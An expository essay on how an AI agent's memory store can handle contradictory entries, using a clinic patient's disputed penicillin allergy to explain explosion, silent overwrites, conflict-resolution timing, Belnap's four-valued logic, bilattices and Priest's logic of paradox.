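# Should an AI agent's knowledge store be allowed to hold contradictions?

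## What a contradiction does to a knowledge store

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues tasks over many steps and often over many days. To carry information between sessions, it needs a knowledge store, also called its memory, where it records claims and consults them later. The store may be a database table, a graph of linked facts or a folder of text notes. If it draws on more than one source, it will sooner or later hold a contradiction, which is a set of claims that cannot all be true, such as a claim and its negation. The agent can then remove one of the claims or keep them all. If it keeps them, it can either reason with a logic that tolerates the conflict or wait to decide between them until someone asks.

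Suppose a clinic's AI assistant stores three entries. An intake form lists Ana as allergic to penicillin, a hospital record lists her as not allergic to it, and an unrelated entry gives the clinic's opening time as nine. Mismatches like Ana's are common enough that hospitals check for them. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new allergy lists of 197 patients a year after a children's research hospital changed its record system.

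### From two entries to any conclusion

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction entails every statement. Logicians call this rule explosion and can derive it in four lines. Let p be "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and q be any statement, such as "the clinic opens at noon".

1. p (from the intake form).
2. So p or q (an "or" statement is true if either side is).
3. Not p (from the hospital record).
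4. So q (one of the two holds, and it isn't p).

The argument assumes nothing about q, so it works equally well for "the clinic never opens" and for "the clinic does not open at noon". Every yes-or-no question about the clinic gets both answers. The entry about nine o'clock is still in the store, but its denial now follows from the store as well.

Logicians usually credit the argument to C. I. Lewis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Anyone who wants to accept lines 1 and 3 but not q must reject something the argument relies on, and *Relevance Logic* (MacFarlane, 2016) reviews the options logicians have tried.

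One is adding a disjunct, the move from p to "p or q". The logician Parry proposed that a conclusion may not mention anything absent from the premises. This stops the argument at line 2, but it also blocks inferences that a working store needs. A safety rule might flag every patient who is "allergic to penicillin or to latex", and the agent could no longer infer that condition from Ana's penicillin allergy, so the rule would not flag her.

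Another candidate for rejection is chaining. Timothy Smiley suggested that each line of the argument could follow from the lines before it without the last line following from the contradiction at the start. Rejecting chaining keeps nearly all of classical reasoning. But an agent chains whenever it builds on a stored conclusion, so it would have to go back to the original premises at every step. The approach also allows a close relative of explosion, the inference from "either p and not p, or r" to "q or r".

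That leaves disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which takes the argument to line 4. There is a decent reason to distrust it here, since the store supports "p or q" only because it supports p, and in a store that also holds p, the entry "not p" no longer rules p out. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap rejected the inference, and Belnap's four-valued logic for computers depends on rejecting it. MacFarlane notes that anyone who wants to keep both of the other steps must reject it. But doing so also blocks useful conclusions in harmless cases. If Ana's rash came from penicillin or peanuts, and a test has ruled out peanuts, a doctor wants the agent to conclude that it was the penicillin.

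A logic is paraconsistent if it blocks explosion. Using one only limits what follows from the two entries; it does not require anyone to believe that Ana both is and is not allergic.

### The store and the reasoner

Explosion is a property of a consequence relation, a rule for what follows from what. A store has no such rule of its own, so it derives nothing from two conflicting rows in a table or two conflicting notes in a text file. A query for the clinic's opening time returns the entry containing "nine", regardless of what the other rows contain about Ana.

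A contradiction causes trouble when a program draws classical consequences from the entries. Many automated theorem provers work by refutation. To show that q follows from the premises, the program adds "not q" and searches for a contradiction. Ana's entries already contain one, so with them among the premises, the program can report "the clinic opens at noon" as proved. Cleaning the data first is only a partial fix because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no general algorithm detects every contradiction. A hidden one can keep producing spurious answers unless the underlying logic is paraconsistent.

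A person who read the two entries would conclude nothing about opening hours. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that this does not prove explosion is a mistake, because implication and inference are different. Implication is a relation between statements, while inference, or reasoning, is a change in what somebody believes, which can involve dropping beliefs as well as adding them. MacFarlane gives the example of someone who believes that trees must shed their leaves every year to live, and also that pines do not shed theirs. These beliefs imply that pines cannot live more than a year, but the sensible response is to drop one of the two beliefs.

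Harman's second reason was that memory is finite, and filling it with trivial consequences ("p or q", "p or r" and so on) would waste it. This applies even more plainly to a store than to a mind. He also thought that "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who finds a contradiction may lack the time or the ability to work out the best repair, and should then, at least sometimes, "acquiesce in the contradiction while trying to keep it fairly isolated".

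Philosophers still dispute how far this protects explosion. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, examined the argument that logic should not contain explosion because people with inconsistent beliefs plainly may not believe whatever they please. He found no principle connecting logic to belief that was both plausible and strong enough to support the argument. Others have since tried a weaker principle, that people have at least a defeasible reason to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, replies that a thinker would have to be aware of the contradiction to exploit it, and that exploiting it is never rational, so such a reason, if it exists, never takes effect.

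That seems right about people, but it is less reassuring for someone building an agent, because a theorem prover draws conclusions from contradictions without any such awareness. Harman's distinction does give the builder a choice between changing the logic and keeping classical logic but adding a procedure that decides which consequences the agent accepts.

Most current agents have no theorem prover. Instead, a language model reads the notes that a search has retrieved and writes an answer. Two contradictory notes about penicillin won't lead it to conclude that the clinic opens at noon, but it may pick one of them arbitrarily and answer from it with confidence.

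*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. The models' confidence was a poor sign of conflict, since four of the six became more certain when a correct document was added before an incorrect one they had previously been given alone. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) found that for Google's Gemma 4, the description of a source, for instance as an official guideline or a fresh update, outweighed its position by about four to one.

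Telling a model to disclose contradictions does not always work. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) told a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering, and it did so in 35.3% of cases. Larger models may well do better, and not all models are sensitive to source order. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), GPT-4o did worse when the trustworthy source came first, while o3-mini showed no detectable difference. The damage is more local than in explosion, since only questions that touch on Ana's allergy go wrong. But it is also harder to spot, because "Ana is not allergic to penicillin" looks like any other answer, whereas "The clinic opens at noon" would puzzle the staff.

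### Silent overwrite

The obvious fix is to keep only one note for the model to read. Suppose the hospital record arrives after the intake form, and the agent replaces "allergic" with "not allergic". This makes the store consistent again, but if the agent leaves no sign that the two claims disagreed, the change is a silent overwrite.

The store has lost Ana's report of an allergy, along with its date and source. It has also lost the record of the disagreement, which might have led a doctor to question her or order a skin test before prescribing. If the hospital had filed another patient's result under her name, no one could recover the correct claim from the store. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) calls this failure "audit erasure".

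Most silent overwrites follow the rule of keeping the newest statement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, applied that rule mechanically to MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory whose conflict questions are supposed to follow it, and answered about 80% of those questions correctly. The failures included 67 questions whose expected answer depended on statements the rule had overwritten. In one example, the benchmark gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, a town in Italy, but the expected answer is New Delhi. This looks like an error in the benchmark, but a real store takes in similar errors, and keeping the newest statement doesn't protect against them.

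### When to decide, and what to keep

A store can keep a history of the claims it has displaced and still have a consistent current view, meaning the claims an agent acts on now. People often treat consistency and history as a single question. The clinic could show "not allergic" as the current value and keep the form's claim behind it, marked as displaced, with its provenance (the record of where a claim came from and when). The current view would be consistent and nothing would be lost. By contrast, a pile of undated, unsigned notes contradicts itself and has no usable history.

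Stores also differ in when they settle conflicts. Write-time resolution settles a conflict when the new claim is stored. Read-time resolution stores both claims and settles the conflict, if at all, when a question is asked. Combining the options for timing and history gives four designs.

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| **Write-time** | "Not allergic" replaces "allergic" for good | "Not allergic" is current; the form's claim stays behind it |
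| **Read-time** | The first question settles the matter, and the agent deletes the losing note | Both notes stay, and every question reopens the matter |

Resolving conflicts at read time without keeping history is an odd design, since the point of waiting is to have both claims available. The other three designs exist, and *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) associates two of them with typical faults. Archives that keep everything return outdated values and decide the same conflict repeatedly, sometimes differently. Memories that overwrite, among which the paper counts the product Mem0, cannot undo a mistaken update. The paper's own system, P-Mem, settles conflicts on arrival and links each displaced value to its replacement. If a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the client later retracts the increase as an error, the link shows which figure to restore.

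In Qin and Lu's tests, P-Mem recovered the displaced value after every retraction and an overwriting memory never did, which is almost true by definition. Their test of long chains of revisions is more informative. P-Mem stayed at 100%, while a system that reconstructed the current value at read time fell to 25%. However, Qin and Lu built that test themselves, and it suits their design because each revision really does replace the last. P-Mem's remaining weakness is that a wrong decision stands until something prompts the agent to revisit it.

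Deciding early also requires a rule. Wang finds four in production systems: accept the newest claim, accept the better-supported claim, wait for confirmation, or apply a policy for that type of fact. For Ana, a policy might be to accept any reported drug allergy until a test rules it out, so the system would accept the hospital record only if it came with a test result. Belief revision theory is the general study of such choices.

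An agent can also notice a conflict at write time without settling it. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory that compares each new claim with the stored ones and offers three options: replace the old claim, keep it, or keep both with a flag for human review. Waiting to settle the conflict has an advantage in a case like Ana's, because the right answer depends partly on who is asking: a doctor about to prescribe should treat her as allergic, while a researcher counting confirmed allergies should leave her out.

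### Conflicts that are only apparent

Some of these decisions are unnecessary because the claims do not really conflict. Under Wang's definition, two stored facts contradict each other only if they give different values for the same attribute of the same subject and the periods they are meant to cover overlap. According to *Strategies for Clarifying Penicillin Allergies When Skin Testing Is Not an Option*, up to 80% of people with a true penicillin allergy lose their sensitivity after ten years. If Ana's form dates from 2009 and the hospital tested her in 2024, each claim can be true for its date. In that case, the form's claim is outdated, and the agent should update the current value.

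If a clerk ticked the wrong box in 2009, the agent should also change the current value to "not allergic", but the history is different. A doctor who avoided penicillin in 2010 was right about Ana's allergy if the record only became outdated later, but was acting on a mistake if the clerk made an error. If it was a clerical error, anything else the agent derived from the form needs checking.

Preferences can seem to contradict each other when each applies in a different context. Ana may want a phone call about appointments and a letter about test results. If an agent stores only "prefers phone" and later "prefers letters", it has left out the conditions that make both true, and choosing either one would be wrong. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes newer states, corrections by the user and claims that hold in different contexts,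 and warns against handling all three by keeping the newest entry.

Entries can also seem to conflict because they use the same word for different things. According to *Strategies for Clarifying Penicillin Allergies*, more than half of reported drug "allergies" are intolerances or side effects such as nausea. Ana may have written "allergic" because the tablets made her sick, while the hospital wrote "not allergic" because her skin test was negative. Wang's definition would count these entries as a contradiction, since it compares their values and assumes they describe the same attribute. The definition has the same problem with Wang's own example, a patient whose medication is recorded first as penicillin and then as amoxicillin. Those entries conflict only if the patient takes one drug at a time.

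On its own, the sentence "Ana is allergic to penicillin" fits all of these readings. An agent needs the date, the source and preferably the original wording to tell them apart, and silently overwriting a claim deletes all of that information.

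## Belnap's four-valued computer

The American logician Belnap (1977), in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic*, proposed a logic for a computer that takes in facts from many people and answers questions by looking up those facts or deducing from them. Its informants are trustworthy on the whole, but none is always right, so sooner or later one will affirm what another has denied. Belnap did not want a small inconsistency of this kind to affect the computer's answers to unrelated questions.

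Having the computer stop and ask a person to resolve each conflict may not be practical, because a store with many informants may hold many conflicts at once, and the people who could settle them may be away or may not know the answer. A doctor who needs Ana's blood group at three in the morning should not have to wait for someone to check her penicillin allergy. The computer scientist Arnon Avron, quoted by Slater (2007) in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, similarly remarked that even if the store ought to end up consistent, getting there reliably takes time, and the store has to keep working in the meantime.

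Belnap used an existing formal system, which logicians call first-degree entailment, or FDE. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) traces the system to a 1963 paper by Anderson and Belnap, and its four values to work by J. Michael Dunn in 1966. Belnap's contribution was to read the four values as a record of what people have told the computer.

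### Values as records of reports

For each basic statement, the computer keeps one mark for whether anybody has affirmed it and another for whether anybody has denied it. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024) emphasise in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* that the marks are independent. A statement can be both affirmed and denied, and one that nobody has affirmed hasn't necessarily been denied. Since each mark is either present or absent, there are four possible values.

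| Value | Affirmed? | Denied? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *true* | yes | no | "The clinic opens at nine" |
| *false* | no | yes | "Ana is diabetic" (a nurse has denied it) |
| *both* | yes | yes | "Ana is allergic to penicillin" |
| *neither* | no | no | "Ana is allergic to latex" (nobody has mentioned it) |

A statement with the value *both* is a glut, and one with the value *neither* is a gap.

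A new report to Belnap's computer can add a mark but never removes one, so it never silently overwrites an earlier report. Before Ana fills in the intake form, "Ana is allergic to penicillin" has the value *neither*. The form adds an affirmation, which changes the value to *true*, and the hospital record adds a denial, which changes it to *both*. The result would be the same if the hospital record had come first, and a second copy of the form would change nothing.

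Belnap described this growth only informally. Antunes and Rodrigues build it into the logic as a series of stages. At these stages, the store can also add records of people it didn't previously cover, such as a newborn baby.

### The two orders and the tables

There are two useful ways to rank the values. The information order ranks them by their marks: *neither* is at the bottom, *true* and *false* are above it, and *both* is at the top. The truth order has *false* at the bottom and *true* at the top, with *both* and *neither* in between and neither of those two above the other. If we treat a value as the set of its marks, with T for an affirmation and F for a denial, the definitions are:

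- x is at most as informative as y if every mark in x is also in y.
- x is at most as true as y if y contains T whenever x does, and x contains F whenever y does.

A new report can only move a statement up the information order, but it can move the statement up or down the truth order. The statement about Ana's allergy moved up the truth order from *neither* to *true*, then down to *both*.

The computer works out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) gives one condition for truth and a separate one for falsity:

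- "not A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true.
- "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true when at least one part is true, and false when both parts are false.

Here a statement is "true" if it has an affirmation, even if it also has a denial, and "false" if it has a denial. Applying the conditions to every combination gives three tables.

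| A | not A |
|---|---|
| *true* | *false* |
| *both* | *both* |
| *neither* | *neither* |
| *false* | *true* |

| A and B | B *true* | B *both* | B *neither* | B *false* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A *true*** | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |
| **A *both*** | *both* | *both* | *false* | *false* |
| **A *neither*** | *neither* | *false* | *neither* | *false* |
| **A *false*** | *false* | *false* | *false* | *false* |

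| A or B | B *true* | B *both* | B *neither* | B *false* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A *true*** | *true* | *true* | *true* | *true* |
| **A *both*** | *true* | *both* | *true* | *both* |
| **A *neither*** | *true* | *true* | *neither* | *neither* |
| **A *false*** | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |

In the truth order, "and" gives the highest value at or below both parts, and "or" gives the lowest value at or above both. These tables let the computer draw conclusions that none of its informants could draw alone. *The Value of the One Value* (Kapsner and Rivieccio, 2023) gives an example in which Anne reports rain in Amsterdam and Ben reports rain in Berlin. Neither knows about the other city, but the computer can infer that it is raining in both.

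Most of the entries are what one would expect, but "*both* and *neither*" is *false*, and "*both* or *neither*" is *true*. Ana's penicillin allergy is *both*, because it was affirmed on the intake form and denied by the hospital. Her latex allergy is *neither*, because nobody has affirmed or denied it. "Ana is allergic to penicillin and latex" is *false*, because denying one allergy is enough to deny the sentence, while affirming it would require affirming both. "Ana is allergic to penicillin or latex" is *true*, because affirming one allergy is enough to affirm the sentence, and nobody has denied the latex allergy.

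*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) verifies the first of these results in the proof checker Lean and describes it as resolving the clash pessimistically. By the same reasoning, "or" resolves it optimistically. Anderson and Belnap themselves found the results odd. The second is more worrying in a clinic, because joining a disputed claim and a missing one with "or" produces a statement with no sign of a dispute.

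The result is less strange if *true* means only that nobody has denied the statement so far. If a test later rules out a latex allergy, the second part becomes *false* and the whole statement becomes *both*, so the dispute reappears. But until then, a doctor who sees only the compound statement's value will not learn that it rests on a contested form. Kapsner has proposed two more values, one of them "contestedly true", to mark such cases. Kapsner and Rivieccio leave open whether there is a satisfying account of what the new values mean.

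### What follows from the store

Besides its tables, FDE needs a definition of entailment to determine which conclusions the computer may draw. A statement is "at least true" if its value is *true* or *both*. Premises entail a conclusion in FDE if the conclusion is at least true under every assignment of the four values that makes all the premises at least true. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (2020) gives this definition for a single premise. In *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics*, Shramko and Wansing (2005) instead use the truth order, where A entails B if the value of B is never lower than that of A.

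The two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks stricter because it also forbids the conclusion from having a denial that the premise lacks. A short argument that goes back to Dunn shows why. If we exchange *both* and *neither* throughout any assignment, the values of compound statements change in the same way, because the tables treat these two values symmetrically. If the conclusion has a denial under some assignment and the premise does not, then the premise is *true* or *neither*, and the conclusion is *false* or *both*. After the exchange, the premise is *true* or *both*, and the conclusion is *false* or *neither*. The premise is then at least true and the conclusion is not, which violates the first definition as well.

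If all the premises are plain *true*, anything they entail must also be plain *true*, because *true* is the highest of the four values. So an FDE reasoner that starts from undisputed entries will never produce a disputed conclusion.

The clinic's store contains "Ana is allergic to penicillin" (p), "Ana is not allergic to penicillin" (not p) and "the clinic opens at nine". These entries do not entail "the clinic opens at noon" (q) if there is an assignment in which all three are at least true and q is not. Let p be *both*, the entry about nine o'clock be *true*, and q be *neither*. Then "not p" is also *both*, so all three entries are at least true. Since q is not, the store does not entail it. The same assignment makes "the clinic does not open at nine" *false*, so the contradiction no longer lets us derive that either.

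The store still entails some things about Ana, including "p and not p" and "p or q". A computer that uses FDE can therefore follow the first three lines of the four-line derivation of explosion, but not the last step to q.

FDE has no logical truths. If every basic statement is *neither*, the tables make every compound statement *neither* too. Even "Ana is allergic to latex or she is not" is *neither* when nobody has said anything about latex. This makes sense for a record of reports, though it would be surprising in a theory of truth.

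### The price of blocking explosion

The step that fails is disjunctive syllogism, and a single assignment is enough to show it.

| Statement | Value | At least true? |
|---|---|---|
| p | *both* | yes |
| q | *false* | no |
| p or q | *both* | yes |
| not p | *both* | yes |

The premises, "p or q" and "not p", are at least true, but the conclusion, q, is not.

The loss is more serious because the inference fails for undisputed statements as well as disputed ones like p. Entailment depends on every possible assignment, including ones that do not match the store. In the earlier case of Ana's rash, a test has ruled out peanuts and no one has ever blamed them specifically, so "the rash came from peanuts" has a denial and no affirmation. FDE still does not allow the conclusion that it was the penicillin. The premise "it was not the peanuts" records the denial, but no sentence built from "not",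 "and" and "or" can express that there is no affirmation.

The loss also affects stored rules. Classical programs often treat "if A then B" as "not A or B". Suppose the clinic has a rule that any patient with a penicillin allergy needs a different antibiotic. For Ana, the rule becomes "Ana is not allergic to penicillin, or she needs a different antibiotic". The hospital record alone makes this at least true, whatever she needs. So the rule and the intake form together do not entail that she needs a different antibiotic. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) gives the general countermodel: if A is *both* and B is not at least true, then A and "not A or B" are still at least true.

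FDE also blocks the inference for a patient with an undisputed allergy. If Ben reports an allergy and no one contradicts him, the inference about him still fails because it has the same form as the one about Ana. Antunes and Rodrigues point out that FDE has no implication of its own that allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B", and they turn to a richer logic that does. A programmer could also keep rules outside the store, as instructions that add B whenever A is at least true. Such a rule would work for Ben, but it would also fire for Ana and mark "Ana needs a different antibiotic" as plain *true*, even though the basis for that conclusion is in dispute.

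Kapsner and Rivieccio would change which values count as good enough to reason from. They argue that a prudent computer should reason from claims that have only support to other claims that have only support. Their example is a crude satnav that displays three messages at a junction: going straight on is wrong, turning left is wrong, and turning left is correct. The driver has a reason to turn left but would be unwise to rely on it. Counting only the value *true* as good enough keeps the same truth tables but changes which inferences are valid. Kapsner and Rivieccio call the result Exactly True Logic.

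Disjunctive syllogism works in this logic. If "not p" is exactly *true*, then p is *false*, and "p or q" can be *true* only if q is. But explosion also returns. Because "p and not p" is never exactly *true*, no assignment makes it good enough while the conclusion fails, so it entails everything. Belnap agreed that this was a drawback in an interview with Heinrich Wansing, which Kapsner and Rivieccio quote. Kapsner and Rivieccio reply that avoiding explosion is no reason to trust disputed data, and that a defender of FDE has to explain why *both* should count as good enough when the values stand for what people have told a computer.

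A wrong turn from the satnav is about equally bad in either direction, but a missed penicillin allergy could kill Ana, while a needless switch to another antibiotic usually does less harm. The agent should therefore warn about the allergy even if its store both affirms and denies it. By the same caution, it should accept a claim such as "it is safe to give Ana penicillin" only if the claim's value is plain *true*. The right threshold seems to depend on what the agent will do with the answer, so no single choice of good-enough values suits the whole store.

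An agent that feeds only undisputed entries into Exactly True Logic would avoid an explosion over Ana's penicillin allergy, because it would leave out both claims about it. But it would first have to find every disputed entry. This is easy for basic statements, which are stored with their marks, but much harder when a contradiction follows only from several complex entries together.

### Bilattices and why four values go a long way

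Belnap's four values are the smallest interesting example of a bilattice, a set of values with two orders, one for truth and one for information. The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg introduced bilattices in the 1980s. Under each order, any two values have a least value above both and a greatest value below both. Negation reverses the truth order and leaves the information order unchanged, as it does in Belnap's table.

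The truth order gives "and" and "or". The information order gives two ways of combining reports. One keeps everything anyone has said, so *true* and *false* combine into *both*. This is how Belnap's computer updates its store. The other keeps only what the reports agree on, so *true* and *false* combine into *neither*. Ana's penicillin allergy would then have the same value as her latex allergy, which nobody has mentioned, and the store would no longer record the dispute.

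Larger bilattices can represent degrees of support. A value might be a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, the first for the evidence in favour of a statement and the second for the evidence against it. If the intake form supports the statement that Ana has the allergy to degree 0.4 and the hospital record opposes it to degree 0.9, the statement has the value (0.4, 0.9). Belnap's four values are then (1, 0) for *true*, (0, 1) for *false*, (1, 1) for *both* and (0, 0) for *neither*. A value is higher in the truth order if it has more support and less opposition, and higher in the information order if it has more of both.

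Ofer Arieli and Avron showed in *The Value of the Four Values* (1998) that, for a wide class of bilattices, these extra values do not produce a different logic. Their theorem applies when the values that count as good enough meet some natural conditions. "A and B" must be good enough exactly when both parts are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one part is. Likewise, what several reports agree on must be good enough exactly when every report is, and the combination of everything they say must be good enough exactly when at least one report is.

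Under those conditions, we need to know only whether each value is good enough and whether its negation is. Suppose that support of at least 0.3 counts as good enough. The claim about Ana's allergy passes with 0.4. Negation exchanges the two numbers, giving (0.9, 0.4), so the negation passes too. When both pass, the value corresponds to *both*, and the other combinations correspond to Belnap's other values in the same way. The conditions guarantee that this translation agrees with the tables, so any countermodel in the larger bilattice becomes a countermodel with four values. The reverse also holds, because every such bilattice contains a copy of Belnap's four values. The same inferences are therefore valid in both.

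The conditions exclude some tempting designs. Exactly True Logic fails them because joining a *both* claim and a *neither* claim with "or" gives a claim that is exactly *true*, even though no part of it is. An agent that accepts a claim whenever its support exceeds its opposition also fails them. Suppose one claim has the value (0.9, 0.8) and another has (0.3, 0.1). The agent accepts both claims but not their conjunction, which takes the lower support and the higher opposition, (0.3, 0.8). Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only which conclusions follow. A doctor may care a great deal whether the evidence against an allergy is 0.9 or 0.31, but the translation into four values discards that difference.

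### A server that receives four-valued reports

Belnap assumed that each informant affirms or denies a statement. Shramko and Wansing object that a computer may get its information from other computers, which may themselves hold contradictory information about a statement, or none. Suppose that the ward, the pharmacy and two outpatient clinics each have a four-valued computer that reports to a hospital server. If the ward's computer reports *true* for Ana's allergy and the pharmacy's reports *both*, the server has received the set {*true*, *both*}. A set of four values has sixteen subsets, including the empty set, so Shramko and Wansing conclude that the server needs sixteen values.

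The usual reply is that the extra values reduce to Belnap's four. If one computer reports *true* and another reports *both*, the server has received an affirmation and a denial, so it can record *both*. Shramko and Wansing answer that *true* here means "only true", so the first computer has also reported that it has no denial on file. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, reducing the two reports to *both* involves "a serious information loss".

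The sixteen values do preserve some useful distinctions. If one computer reports *true* and another reports *false*, each has a consistent record, but they disagree. If a single computer reports *both*, the conflict lies within its own records, and the people who run it may be able to fix it. With only Belnap's four values, the server would record *both* in either case. It also couldn't distinguish a computer that has checked its records and found nothing about Ana from one that has not replied.

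The sixteen values also avoid the odd result about *both* and *neither*. They have separate orders for truth and falsity, and each order has its own version of "and". If one part of a conjunction is reported as *both* and the other as *neither*, the version based on truth gives a gap and the version based on falsity gives a glut, so the conjunction isn't plain *false* under either version.

But the number of values grows very fast. If the server reports to another server, the second one needs a value for every subset of the sixteen, or 65,536 values. Shramko and Wansing prove, however, that the valid inferences for sixteen values are exactly those of FDE when "and", "or" and "not" are all based on the truth order, or all on the falsity order. So the extra values don't change what a server can infer from the reports unless it mixes the two sets of connectives.

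If AI agents that share a store each add the original reports, such as the intake form and the hospital record, every report is a plain affirmation or denial, and Belnap's four values are enough to summarise them. Shramko and Wansing's objection applies when agents write only summaries of what they know. Four values do lose information in that case, but keeping the reports' provenance is a better remedy than using sixteen values. A set such as {*true*, *false*} doesn't show which agent reported what, or how many agents reported each value. A list of the reports, with the agent's name beside each value, contains all of that, and the server can compute four or sixteen values from it when needed.

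Sharing causes a more serious problem if one of the systems cannot represent gluts. Martins and colleagues describe three linked databases that use different logics. The first has all four values, the second has every value except *neither*, and the third has every value except *both*. When the third reads a statement that is *both* in the first, their translation rule turns it into *false*. Under that rule, a pharmacy system that cannot hold contradictions would read "Ana is allergic to penicillin" as *false*, with no indication that her own form listed the allergy.

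### Being told that something is true

Belnap called his values "epistemic", in contrast to "ontological" truth, which concerns how things are. The value *true* means only that somebody has affirmed a statement and nobody has denied it. If every informant has copied the same mistake from an old form, a false statement will have the value *true*. Likewise, *both* does not mean that Ana is and is not allergic. Some philosophers think some contradictions are true, for instance in paradoxes about truth, but Kapsner and Rivieccio report that Belnap never had much sympathy for the idea.

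The values also leave out most of what someone would need to settle a conflict, such as who made each report, when, and how credible it is. "Ana is allergic to penicillin" is marked *both* whether her form is out of date or a clerk ticked the wrong box.

Martins and colleagues use a logic that adds one piece of this information. Its fifth and sixth values are for statements that an authorised user has certified as reliably true or reliably false, and these statements obey classical logic. If the allergy clinic certifies its skin test, "Ana is allergic to penicillin" becomes certified false, and the agent can use disjunctive syllogism on it again. But a statement cannot be both certified false and affirmed, so the value no longer shows that Ana's form listed the allergy. The agent would have to store the form elsewhere.

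Even without a dispute about reliability, the lack of provenance causes trouble when people withdraw what they have said. Suppose Ana phones the clinic to say she misread the question on the form and has never reacted to penicillin. The agent should remove the affirmation if the form was its only source, but keep it if her mother had also reported a reaction. The stored value is *both* in either case, so an agent that kept only the value cannot tell which to do.

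## Priest's logic of paradox and the recovery of ordinary inference

An agent that reasons in FDE cannot conclude that penicillin caused a rash by ruling out peanuts, even when nobody disputes any of the entries. Logicians have looked for ways to recover these inferences without bringing back explosion. Much of this work starts from the logic of paradox (LP), a slightly simpler logic that the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979. Florencio Asenjo had found the same logic earlier and called it a calculus of antinomies.

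### Three values instead of four

LP keeps Belnap's values *true*, *false* and *both* but has no *neither*, so its tables are the FDE tables without the rows and columns for that value. If we write *true* as 1, *both* as ½ and *false* as 0, then "not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" has the larger. Entailment works as in FDE, where *true* and *both* count as at least true.

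LP allows fewer assignments than FDE, so every inference that is valid in FDE is also valid in LP. LP also validates the inferences that fail in FDE only when some sentence is neither true nor false. Every logical truth of classical logic, such as "Ana is allergic to latex or she is not", is a logical truth of LP, whereas FDE has no logical truths. Suppose the store records that Ben has surgery on Tuesday but contains nothing about latex. In LP, the agent can infer that Ben either has surgery and is allergic to latex, or has surgery and is not allergic, so it can plan for both cases. It can't infer this in FDE, because both halves of the statement have the value *neither*.

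The drawback is that LP's values no longer match the store's records, because LP has no value for a statement that nobody has mentioned. The agent has to treat the entries as premises and let an unmentioned statement, such as "Ana is allergic to latex", be true, false, or both. The store then entails neither the statement nor its negation.

LP does not recover disjunctive syllogism. The FDE counterexample uses only the values *both* and *false*, which LP also has, so it is also a counterexample in LP. For the same reason, a rule written as "not A or B" does not let us infer B from A.

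Priest believes that some contradictions are true. The standard example is "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is. But using LP doesn't require this belief, because *both* can instead represent conflicting reports, as it did for Belnap. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) treats temporary contradictions as the typical case. These come from faulty instruments, unfinished theories or mistakes, and later work can resolve them.

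### Consistency as a default

Disjunctive syllogism goes wrong only when a glut is involved, and most statements in a store are not gluts. In *Minimally inconsistent LP* (1991), Priest therefore proposed treating consistency as a default assumption. The agent no longer checks a conclusion against every assignment that fits the store, but only against those with no unnecessary gluts. The procedure has four steps:

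1. Find every assignment that makes all the entries at least true. These are the models of the store.
2. For each model, list the basic statements that have the value *both*.
3. Discard a model if another model's list contains some of the same gluts, or none, and nothing else.
4. Accept a conclusion if it is at least true in every model that remains.

Suppose the store has two entries about Ana and two about Ben:

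- Ana is allergic to penicillin (p).
- Ana is not allergic to penicillin (not p).
- Ben's rash came from peanuts or from latex (r or s).
- Ben's rash did not come from peanuts (not r).

The entries about Ana force p to be *both*. The last entry allows r to be *false* or *both*. If r is *false*, s must be *true* or *both* to satisfy "r or s", but if r is *both*, s can have any of the three values. This gives five models.

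| p | r | s | Gluts | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *both* | *false* | *true* | p | yes |
| *both* | *false* | *both* | p, s | no |
| *both* | *both* | *true* | p, r | no |
| *both* | *both* | *both* | p, r, s | no |
| *both* | *both* | *false* | p, r | no |

LP does not entail that latex caused the rash, because s is false in the last model. In that model the peanut result is disputed, although nothing in the store suggests that it is. Minimally inconsistent LP (minimal LP) discards that model and every other model with a glut besides p. In the one remaining model s is true, so the agent can conclude that latex caused the rash.

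The contradiction about Ana still doesn't imply "The clinic opens at noon" (q), because q can be false without adding a glut. Adding "p or q" to the store would not change this, because p is both true and false in every model, which makes "p or q" at least true whatever the clinic's hours are. Disjunctive syllogism therefore works for Ben's undisputed test but fails for Ana's disputed allergy.

Step 3 compares the lists by containment, not length. If one model's only glut is p and another's gluts are r and s, neither list contains the other, so both models can remain.

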